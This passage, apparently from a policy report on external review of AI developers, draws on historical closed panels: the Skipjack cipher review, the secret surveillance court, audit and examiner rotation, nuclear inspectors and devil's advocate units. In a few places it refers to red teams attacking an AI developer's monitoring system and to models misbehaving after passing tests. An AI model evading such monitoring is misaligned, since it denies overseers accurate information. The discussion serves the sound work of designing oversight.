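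Presidents' different opinions about the economy probably explain part of this gap. But they also have their own staff, and regional boards choose them, subject to the governors' approval. An AI reviewer whom the developer selects and can dismiss has less protection. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies affected some of its judgement calls. Secret ballots among reviewers would do little to reduce this pressure if the developer still knew which organisation had reached which conclusion, and a fixed term of access would help more.

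## What happened when closed panels reviewed secret material

Outsiders rarely see the evidence given to a secret panel, so studies of voting and discussion can't measure how often such panels reach the right answer. In two American cases, outsiders eventually saw the evidence. Five cryptographers examined a secret government cipher in 1993, and the government published it five years later. From 2006, judges on a secret court approved the collection of Americans' phone records, and a contractor leaked the programme to the press in 2013.

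### The five cryptographers and Skipjack

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and other messages but still let police with legal authority decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Critics suspected the agency had built in a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only it could use. To reassure them, the President offered outside experts access to the cipher, on the understanding that they would report publicly.

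The standards agency NIST chose whom to invite. Gomes (1993), in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*, reported that six of the eleven experts it asked declined. Those who accepted had to get a security clearance and keep the cipher's workings secret. Gomes gives no reasons for the refusals, but these terms may have put off the people who trusted the NSA least.

David Maher, one of the five who accepted, worked for AT&T, which was building a secure telephone around the chip. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) disclosed in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that he continued that work during the review.

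The panel met for three days in June, when Skipjack's designer explained every feature, and for three more in July. Between the meetings, the members divided up the work. For example, Ernest Brickell specified tests, and Dorothy Denning ran them on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA staff. NIST had asked the members for individual findings, but they agreed at their first meeting to combine these in a joint report. Readers therefore could not tell whether all five were equally confident.

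Brickell and colleagues admitted that a full evaluation would have taken many years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They learned that dozens of the agency's analysts had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The agency included some less experienced people because older approaches had not shaped their thinking. So the NSA had sought some epistemic diversity inside a closed organisation.

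The panel reported on 28 July that nobody would soon break Skipjack by trying every key. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there were 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for a search of all Skipjack's keys to cost as little as a search of all DES's keys did in 1993. The panel also found no significant risk of a shortcut, and concluded that the cipher would stay strong even if an enemy learned how it worked. Denning later testified that Skipjack contained no trapdoor.

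The five reviewers were less independent than their different employers suggest. All of them relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own testing. If the agency's analysts had missed a method of attack, the panel would probably have missed it too.

### The cipher after 1998

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. The cipher scrambles each block of a message in 32 rounds. Within a day of its release, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had found an attack on a 16-round version, and they and Alex Biryukov soon found one on a 31-round version (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir 2005, *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*).

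Their method starts with pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The panel had already tried ordinary differential cryptanalysis, which looks for differences that appear unusually often between the encrypted versions. Biham and colleagues looked for differences that could never appear. They found a starting difference that leaves the last quarter of the block identical in both messages after twelve rounds. Working back twelve rounds from a certain final difference, they found that the last quarter must differ at that point. The starting difference therefore never leads to the final one across the 24 rounds, so an attacker can rule out any key that implies it did.

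Crossing off keys this way breaks the 31-round version about four times faster than trying every key. On the full 32 rounds it would be slower than trying every key. Another researcher claimed an attack on the full cipher in 2002 but later acknowledged that none was known.

As far as anyone has shown, the panel was right about Skipjack. Wider access still gave cryptographers a general method of attack that also worked on other ciphers, and it showed them how little room for error Skipjack's design left. When Biham's group removed three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations, which combine bits, they could break all 32 rounds in seconds on a personal computer. The NSA may have known exactly how much scrambling it needed, or it may have been lucky. The panel did not report how close to failure the design was, and its five members were unlikely to find out in five weeks.

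### The flaw in the rest of Clipper

The more embarrassing discovery came four years before Skipjack's release, and it concerned a part of Clipper that the panel had put off. To let police read messages, each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. This arrangement is called key escrow. At the start of a conversation, a chip sent a package of 128 bits called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It consisted of:

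- 32 bits that identified the chip
- 80 bits that held the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key
- a 16-bit checksum, a short code for detecting errors or tampering

The chip encrypted the whole package with another key that all the chips shared. Police who intercepted the package could use the shared key to read the chip's number, obtain the two halves of that chip's key, and use them to recover the key for the conversation.

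A receiving chip would not decrypt a message without a valid package, but it did not have the sending chip's key, so it could not check most of the package's contents. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls discovering that the chip relied on the checksum alone. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random package had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. Someone could try random packages on their own chip until one passed, then send it with the message. The recipient's chip would accept it, but police would recover nothing useful.

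Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. After the NSA gave a briefing there, he and his colleague Steve Bellovin posted a sober summary online with the agency's permission. The NSA then invited him to its headquarters and gave him a card containing a related chip. The agency asked only that he experiment with it, and agreed that he could publish the results.

Blaze saw much less than the panel. He never learned how Skipjack worked and never read the classified design of the access field. He could only send data to the card and see what came back, but nobody had told him what to investigate. He wondered how the chip forced people to include a valid package, and experimented until he knew. His work is a good example of what structured access can achieve with simple queries, provided the outsider chooses the question.

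The panel did look at parts of the wider system. The NSA briefed it on the access field, and Walter Tuchman studied how well the chips resisted reverse engineering. But parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so the panel left the full system to a later report. Before the first report appeared, Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival form of encryption, had warned Gomes that examining only part of Clipper would be of limited value. But Bidzos was worried about other ways to intercept messages, while Blaze found a way to block police access.

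Blaze's discovery also weakened one of the panel's reasons for keeping Skipjack secret. Brickell and colleagues had written that publishing the cipher would let people build compatible devices that did not give police access. Blaze showed that people could defeat police access even on an official chip, while the cipher was still secret.

The government played down the flaw. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that users' messages were as safe from eavesdroppers as before, and quoted Blaze's draft, which said that a 28-minute delay was too long for a phone call. The statement added that government researchers had known people could defeat the access feature and had accepted this. If so, insiders had judged the flaw tolerable, but the public, whom the government was asking to adopt Clipper, had not heard about it. An outsider's discovery can therefore matter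 even when insiders already know about it.

Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without his paper. A growing store of everyone's keys would have tempted thieves, and the scheme needed expensive hardware when software could do encryption almost for free. People could see both problems from the public announcement. The government had asked the panel about the part of Clipper that the NSA was best at. The question was fair, because critics had suggested there might be a trapdoor, but a good answer was only weak evidence that Clipper was a good idea. An AI developer could get a similarly reassuring report by asking reviewers whether its model misbehaves in tests and not whether its monitoring would detect later misbehavior.

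### A court that heard only the government

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on requests for surveillance inside the United States. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven judges from among ordinary federal judges, and one is on duty each week. Government lawyers submit an application, the court's own legal staff look for weaknesses in it, and the judge decides. During the years of the phone records programme, nobody normally argued against the application.

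The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest official history of the programme. The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001, on the President's authority alone. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In May 2006 the government asked the court to approve the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

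Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request in a ten-page order that set rules for using the records but did not explain why the law allowed the NSA to collect them. The court then renewed its approval about every 90 days, roughly thirty times by January 2014. No judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal basis until August 2013, nearly three months after *The Guardian* revealed the programme.

The government's lawyers supported the 2006 application with a long legal argument. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later compared it with the law and found several points on which they had said nothing:

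| What the law required, in the board's view | What the programme did | What the government's lawyers told the court in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Records must be relevant to a specific investigation | Collected nearly all of certain companies' call records, before any link to a case | Analysts could find terrorists' calls only if they had all the records |
| Companies hand over records they already have | Made companies supply new records every day | Did not discuss whether the law allowed this |
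| The FBI receives the records | Sent them to the NSA | Did not discuss the law's references to the FBI |
| Phone companies may share customers' records with the government only in listed circumstances | Relied on a kind of order that is not on the list | Did not mention this law; the government raised it in late 2008 |

An opposing lawyer would very likely have raised the points in the last three rows, since they come from reading the laws involved and require no secret information. The judge or the court's staff may have noticed them too, but without a written opinion nobody can tell whether they did.

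The court's own count for July to September 2013 showed that 24.4% of the matters the government submitted changed substantially after the court or its staff raised questions. This was just after the leak, when the judges may have been especially careful. Former judges told the board that they were comfortable hearing only the government on an ordinary warrant, where the question is mostly whether the facts justify watching one person, but they thought opposing arguments would greatly improve their decisions on whole new programmes.

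Phone companies had as much access to the orders as anyone outside the government and could have challenged them, but they had little to gain from a secret legal fight on their customers' behalf. The board found only one substantive challenge to a surveillance demand in the court's history, which Yahoo brought over a different programme.

### Relying on the NSA for the facts

The judges also depended on the government to tell them whether it was obeying their orders. Those orders allowed analysts to search the phone records only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that an automated NSA system had been comparing each day's new records with a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met that test. The system had done this since the court first approved the programme, and sworn statements to the court had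 described it inaccurately.

The department promptly told the court. The NSA explained that it had thought the rules applied only to records already in its archive, which Judge Reggie Walton said "strains credulity". Its director also admitted that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. Like participants in hidden-profile experiments, the people who wrote the reports to the court and those who ran the software each knew part of the truth, and the judges could not combine the parts themselves.

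More violations emerged over the following months. Analysts had run searches without realising which database they were using, and other agencies had been able to see results that the NSA should have withheld. Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to comply. For six months the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it wanted to search. But Walton let the collection continue, partly because the government kept telling him it was vital to national security.

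The claim that the programme was valuable did not hold up well either. After classified briefings, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board saw no sign of bad faith, so honest officials can apparently mislead a reviewer for years about both the safety and the value of a complicated system.

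AI reviewers are in a similar position when a developer describes its own monitoring to them. They can test some of the developer's claims, as METR and Redwood Research did when they attacked OpenAI's monitoring system. The surveillance court's judges could question government witnesses, but they had no engineers of their own to inspect the NSA's software.

### What changed after the leak

The American Civil Liberties Union sued about a week after the first news story. A district court sided with the government, but in May 2015 the Second Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The oversight board had reached the same conclusion sixteen months earlier. After the ruling, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215 after a transition period. According to Lawfare, the appeals court let the collection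 continue until the transition ended on 29 November 2015.

Publicity didn't change the surveillance court's view. Two of its judges published opinions defending the programme in the autumn of 2013, and the court renewed it again in January 2014. Two of the oversight board's five members also disagreed that the programme was illegal, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*. Competent people read the law differently, so the court's error is less clear-cut than a broken cipher. The leak mattered mostly because it let people outside the court bring the question before other judges.

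It is harder to say whether the court needed to be more open or only needed someone to argue the other side. In a separate opinion in the appeals case, *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al* (2015), Judge Robert Sack accepted that a court handling secrets has limited room to be open, but thought the lack of an opponent "may be another matter".

Sack's example was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. During the public part of the hearing, Judge Murray Gurfein seemed to lean towards the government. In the closed part, the newspaper's lawyers pressed a government witness to say exactly which passages would do harm, and why. Gurfein began to change his mind, and he ruled that publication would not seriously damage national security. Years later, the Solicitor General who had argued the government's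 case wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

The argument that changed Gurfein's mind took place in secret, which suggests that a closed panel can correct itself if somebody in the room has a reason to object. But the newspaper's lawyers already had the documents, so letting them argue in secret revealed nothing new to them. In the surveillance court, by contrast, admitting an opponent would have meant trusting one more person with secrets. Congress later provided for outside advocates in some of the court's cases.

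The oversight board's review also suggests that the reviewers and their procedure mattered, not only the secrecy. Like the court, the board saw classified opinions and documents, but it also questioned critics of the programme in public. By law, no more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. Unlike the court, it could ask whether the programme was worth having. The comparison is imperfect because the board began its study after the leak, when the political mood had changed. It might have started sooner, but it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012.

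The board also thought the government could have kept its operations secret while being open about the law. It recommended that judges separate sensitive facts from legal reasoning in their opinions so that the public could read the reasoning. But in this case, announcing that Section 215 allowed bulk collection would have told terrorists that the NSA probably had everyone's phone records. AI developers can often separate the two more easily. A company could publish the standard its reviewers used to decide whether monitoring was adequate and withhold details that would help someone evade the monitoring.

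### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The Skipjack panel and the surveillance court both had deep access, but their tasks differed. The cryptographers looked for flaws in a finished cipher, and outsiders could test their answer by attacking the same cipher once it was published. The judges had to assess a continuing programme through other people's descriptions of it, and their mistakes lasted longer and were harder to prove. The judges' task is closer to judging the risk that an AI company poses.

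Another American case that often comes up in arguments about closed review is the mistaken 2002 intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 a Senate committee blamed the mistake on groupthink. Like Irving Janis in his original case studies, the committee started from a known failure, which weakens its diagnosis. The analysts could also have shared a mistaken assumption because they relied on the same poor sources, without anyone suppressing doubts.

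The US biosecurity board's 2011–2012 review of research papers on H5N1 bird flu is more encouraging. Its members changed their advice during the review, and they remained divided about one of the papers even though they had full access to all of them.

Famous cases can't show how often closed panels fail, because failures are much more likely to become public than successes. Suppose closed panels get 10 of 100 reviews wrong. If half of the failures but only one in thirty of the successes become public, people will hear of five failures and three successes. Closed panels will seem to fail more than 60% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

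Secrecy also hides failures, which can create the opposite bias. The phone records programme ran with the court's approval for seven years before the public could question it. If only one failure in twenty became public, even a long list of scandals would understate the problem.

The secret review of Skipjack was sound, and outsiders were able to check it, which is unusual. In 2011, Blaze believed Skipjack was the only NSA-designed cipher of its kind that the agency had ever released. It belonged to a family of ciphers that protected classified messages, and the agency says it evaluated the others with the same care. Outsiders can't tell how many of those evaluations were right.

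AI developers and their reviewers could avoid some of this bias by announcing each review when it starts, along with the question it is meant to answer, and setting a date to release whatever evidence is no longer dangerous by then. Outsiders could then check a panel's successes as well as its failures, and would notice if a review quietly disappeared.

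## Does rotating the reviewers help?

A small panel can replace its reviewers after a fixed time. The new reviewers may not share the assumptions that the panel has settled into, and they have fewer friendships at the company to protect. Over several years, rotation also lets more people examine the system than the panel can seat at once.

An organisation such as METR can send different employees, or a developer can replace METR with another organisation. A fixed group of reviewers can also swap tasks, so that someone who has been testing the monitoring system starts reading training records. Swapping tasks brings no outside knowledge into the group, but nobody new has to learn the developer's secrets. Replacing the organisation changes the most, because the new people come with different methods, software and managers.

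### Audit partners

Much of the research on rotation comes from accounting. American rules require the partner who leads a listed company's audit to step down after five years, and a colleague at the same firm usually takes over. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, studies the effects at American public companies from 2008 to 2014. CPA Practice Advisor puts the sample at 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms, with 2,385 mandatory changes of partner.

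On average, the study found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look made them better. Audit teams worked more hours after a change of partner, although their fees fell, and both effects later reversed. The extra hours probably include time spent getting to know the client. Because the rule removes every partner after five years, the study can't show what would happen if partners stayed for fifteen. The new partner also inherits the firm's files and methods, so this is a mild form of rotation.

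Changing the whole audit firm loses more knowledge. In Italy, which has long made listed companies change audit firms every nine years, Mara Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

The evidence from China is more favourable. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, counted audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Auditors required more of them in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A new partner's fresh look at the accounts could explain only the second increase, since the old partner was still in charge during the first. Departing partners were probably more careful because they knew a successor would soon see their work. An AI review panel might get that benefit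 without replacing anyone, if its members knew that another team would check a sample of their work.

In China, audit partners who rotate off a client may return after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that returning partners tended to treat their old clients more favourably. Companies that had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended were also more likely to get their old partner back, which suggests that some were escaping a strict replacement. CUHK Business School adds that close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors cast doubt on whether the rule works. If an AI developer could bring back a reviewer it liked after a short break, rotation would do little to weaken their ties.

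### Bank examiners

Every five years, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which both supervise American banks, reassign the people who lead the supervision of large banks. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), rotates its lead examiners but not its case managers, who review the examiners' reports and handle communication with the bank.

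The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, advised the FDIC in *Bank Supervision* (2024) to consider also rotating the case managers for large banks, in case they grew too close to the bankers. The FDIC disagreed, replying that case managers work in regional offices, are themselves a safeguard against examiners becoming too friendly with banks, and are subject to other controls. The GAO has since repeated its advice, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

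The GAO's evidence came from interviews in which some examiners said case managers had held questionable informal meetings with banks. The GAO did not test whether rotation reduces such behaviour. The Federal Reserve requires rotation but was still slow to act on the problems it had found at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratings from 25,245 examinations of bank holding companies with the ratings that a statistical model predicted from earlier ratings and financial data. Some examiners were persistently tougher than others, so rotating them at least prevents a bank from keeping a lenient one indefinitely. But the average strictness of all examiners also changed over time. It was lowest during the 2008 financial crisis, peaked in 2014 and fell again before the bank failures of 2023.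 Rotation cannot correct an error that all examiners are making at once. GAO (2019) describes a related problem, "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook, usually through shared education or experience. Rotation would not correct this if the new examiner had the same background as the old one.

### Agencies that take turns

State and federal agencies also take turns examining many American banks, under the same rules and on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for them. States whose examiners were more lenient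 than the federal ones had more bank failures.

*Inconsistent Regulators* is the best evidence here for rotating organisations, because federal and state examiners reached different conclusions about the same banks. But a strict team's work may not last. According to a later version of the paper, state examiners partly counteracted the federal downgrades.

The order of the turns also mattered. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used the schedule to compare similar banks that happened to get a stricter or a more lenient supervisor early in the 2008 crisis. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.4%. Stricter supervisors closed failing banks about a year sooner, and those failures cost the deposit insurance fund about 9% less relative to the banks' assets. The downside was that stricter supervision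 also reduced lending.

If two AI review organisations took turns, a dangerous model might arrive during the more lenient one's turn. Having both answer the most important questions at the same time would avoid this but cost more. If they do take turns, particular tests could be unannounced, to make it harder to tidy up beforehand.

### Nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Like embedded evaluators, they work every day among the people they check. The NRC has repeatedly changed its limit on how long they may stay. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) covers the first two decades, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the latest change.

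| When | Limit at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Objectivity had not been a problem, and many plants would have two inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look and a larger pool of experienced staff |
| From late 1997 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | To save money on relocation |
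| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

The 1984 change followed a GAO evaluation, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. Inspectors generally told the GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. Some said that after a couple of years, isolated faults they had noticed early on began to form patterns, which led them to deeper problems. A reviewer who leaves after a year may miss these patterns.

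The NRC also lost staff because it forced inspectors to move. When it began reassigning inspectors to plants, 17% of its reactor operations inspectors left in a year, up from 3.5% the year before, and new inspectors needed 18 to 24 months of training. The NRC had not found that inspectors losing their objectivity was a significant problem. Canada had kept inspectors at its plants for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and it reported no cases of inspectors losing their objectivity.

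Callan nevertheless wrote that experience showed the five-year limit had helped inspectors stay objective, but he gave no measurements. His figures also show that many inspectors moved long before the limit. In November 1997, ordinary resident inspectors had spent an average of only 1.4 years at their current plants, and 39 people left a programme of about 175 that year. An AI evaluator that keeps losing staff to better-paid jobs may already have more rotation than it wants.

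*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) supported the ten-year limit because compulsory moves made it hard to fill posts and keep staff. The NRC ordered an assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention. None of these reviews measured whether long-serving inspectors find fewer problems, which would also be useful to know.

The NRC also uses a milder form of rotation. Its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires resident inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. In 1983, an inspector told the GAO that seeing other plants helped with subjective questions, such as how clean a plant should be. AI reviewers who have seen the monitoring at only one company could benefit from similar visits, if the companies let them in.

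### New judges, same programme

The American surveillance court that approved the bulk collection of phone records also changed its members regularly. Its judges serve staggered terms of at most seven years and cannot serve again. Every judge who was on the court when it first approved the programme in May 2006 had therefore left by the time of the leak in June 2013, but the court kept renewing its approval throughout that period.

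If each of the roughly thirty renewals had been a fresh look, with an independent one-in-ten chance that the judge would reject the programme's legal basis, the chance of at least one rejection would have been about 96%. The judges may have agreed with the government, as some did publicly after the leak, but there are also good reasons to doubt that the renewals were fresh looks. The new judges had similar training, and the Chief Justice had appointed them too. They normally heard only the government's side, and each could see that colleagues had already approved the programme. None of them noticed the violations that Justice Department lawyers reported in 2009.

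New METR employees at Anthropic would be in a similar position if they had trained in the same field as their predecessors, read their notes and heard the same explanations from Anthropic's staff. A handover saves time but makes this more likely. The NRC typically allows about three months for a handover, and Gipper and colleagues found that American audit firms have the next partner shadow the current one. New reviewers could keep some of the benefit of a fresh look by reading a sample of the raw evidence and writing down their questions before the handover begins.

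### A six-person team with two newcomers a year

Suppose a developer gives a team of six reviewers access, and the two longest-serving members leave at the end of each year. After the fifth change, 16 people have served and ten have left. Two of the current members have two years' experience, two have one year and two have just arrived, so the average is one year. That average rises to two years just before the next change. The table compares this with other rates of replacement, assuming that each newcomer spends six months learning the company's systems, which is the low end of the estimates for nuclear inspectors.

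| Members replaced each year | People who have served | Former members who know the secrets | Average experience just after the fifth change | Working time newcomers spend learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 5 years | None after the start |
| One | 11 | 5 | 2.5 years | 8% |
| Two | 16 | 10 | 1 year | 17% |
| Three | 21 | 15 | 0.5 years | 25% |

If new reviewers take a year to learn the job, the team that replaces two members annually loses a third of its working time. New reviewers also need security clearance, so they must apply for it well before anyone leaves.

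The benefit of rotation depends on the task. In the earlier example of an unusual flaw, sixteen randomly chosen reviewers have a 15% chance of finding it, compared with 6% for six. For judging risk, the gain may be tiny. If reviewers' errors correlate at 0.5, six reviewers provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and sixteen provide only as much as 1.9. Even that gain assumes someone could combine estimates made years apart.

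Even for finding flaws, rotation helps only if the replacements come from a wide pool. METR has about 35 employees, so a team of this kind would use almost half of them in five years, and they would all come from one organisation. If the developer approves individual reviewers, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff, each replacement also gives it another chance to refuse somebody it expects to be difficult. Drawing names by lot would prevent the developer from screening reviewers in this way.

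A developer could instead keep four of the six reviewers for five years and give the other two places to visitors, who each stay for one year. Sixteen people would still have served after the fifth change, but the team's average experience would be 3.3 years instead of one. The long-serving members could follow patterns over time and make the overall judgement of risk, while the visitors could concentrate on finding flaws, where newcomers have an advantage. But the visitors would spend half their year learning, and the four who stayed would have more time to grow close to the developer. Ten former reviewers would also still know the developer's secrets, so it makes sense to choose visitors who know things that the long-serving members do not.

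## Do assigned critics and rival teams help?

New reviewers may simply agree with the old ones, as the surveillance court's judges seem to have done. Another option is to make disagreement somebody's job. There are four common ways to do this, and people often confuse them:

- A devil's advocate argues against the group on instruction, whatever they personally believe.
- An authentic dissenter argues against the group because they think it is wrong.
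- A red team attacks a plan or system to see whether it fails.
- In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on a test and on what each side predicts.

METR and Redwood Research acted as a red team, attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. Nobody needed to know what the two researchers believed about AI risk, because their attacks either worked or didn't. A panel judging risk, by contrast, has to decide how much weight to give an argument that nobody can prove, and it may matter whether the person making the argument believes it.

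### Experiments on devil's advocates

In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Many of these experiments also tested dialectical inquiry, in which the critic builds a complete rival plan from opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, report that both techniques had improved on unchallenged expert advice.

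It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. An earlier experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues found that dialectical inquiry produced the better assumptions. In that experiment, groups that simply sought consensus made worse recommendations but were happier with them and more eager to keep working together, which matters for a panel that has to last for years.

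Unchallenged advice is easy to improve on, though. A panel could also look for someone who really disagrees, and the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared such dissenters with assigned critics. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments, in which people discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people, but the experimenters had written them beforehand. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others also preferred a low award. The third either agreed too, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

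Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate seemed to think mostly of more support for their original opinion, and did not explore other possibilities in the way that sincere dissent encourages.

One possible reason is that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned argument, and one known to disagree with it. This time the study measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the authentic dissenter did better than all three.

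Most surprisingly, the argument was less stimulating even when the devil's advocate sincerely agreed with it, apparently because it had been assigned. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. If an AI reviewer honestly thinks a developer has underestimated a risk, a chair who thanks them for "playing devil's advocate" may give the others an excuse to stop listening.

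Two German experiments using different tasks support Nemeth's view. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and recorded what information they chose to read. Groups whose members started with different preferences read less one-sidedly than groups that started in agreement, and these differences reduced one-sided reading more than adding a devil's advocate did. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt's team gave 135 groups a hidden-profile task, in which the facts about job candidates were split among the members. Groups that started in disagreement found the best candidate more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong, which suggests that a dissenter can help a panel without being right.

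De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense. The experiments were also short, their participants had no careers at stake, and Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions rather than the outcomes of real decisions. An organiser can appoint a devil's advocate to any panel, but can include an authentic dissenter only if someone disagrees and is willing to say so.

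### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel by attacking in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence set up a review department in 1974 on the recommendation of an official inquiry, according to Al Majalla. Its job was to check and contradict the assessments of other branches, and people nicknamed it *ifcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true". *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes American intelligence agencies' own attempt to institutionalise devil's advocacy in the same decade.

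On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit later said he had challenged this belief four times in the previous weeks. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports his account, which Channel 12 television had obtained. He said he sent a note to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 September, sent another and gave a speech on the 26th, and repeated his case to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

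This is good evidence that somebody warned of trouble, but weaker evidence that anybody foresaw the attack. The officer gave his account in a letter dated 3 December, when everyone knew what had happened. According to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), the headline of Channel 12's article quoted him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". The warning, as reported, did not describe an invasion. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, wrote in his Hebrew essay *The Perfect Storm* that it was not known whether the unit had published a dissenting view of Hamas's plans in Gaza, and that if it had, the view influenced nobody.

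Hanauer and Connell note that the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, but doubt that a bigger one would have persuaded the generals. Kuperwasser thinks the unit had lost influence mainly because people knew it didn't necessarily believe the opposing view it presented. Nemeth's participants seem to have discounted devil's advocates in much the same way.

There can be a good reason to discount them. Suppose the chance of an attack in the next month is 5%. A unit that always argues against a reassuring assessment will give a warning whether or not an attack is coming, so the warning by itself leaves the chance at 5%. Now suppose another unit warns only when it is convinced, and that it does so before 60% of attacks and in 10% of quiet months. After a warning from this unit, the chance of an attack is:

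(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

A unit told to argue a position may still have excellent evidence, but a busy general has to read it to find out. The unit could avoid this problem by also stating its own estimate.

### Sincere critics and rival agencies in Israel

Sincere dissenters did no better in 2023. A non-commissioned officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit, known publicly as "V", warned that Hamas had rehearsed a detailed plan and could carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary". Since the 1973 war, military intelligence had required anyone who disagreed with its assessment to circulate a document explaining why. According to Kuperwasser, people rarely followed this procedure, and nobody did before Hamas attacked. V wrote to a small group instead. Kuperwasser thinks a formal document would have reached senior officers and obliged them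 to respond.

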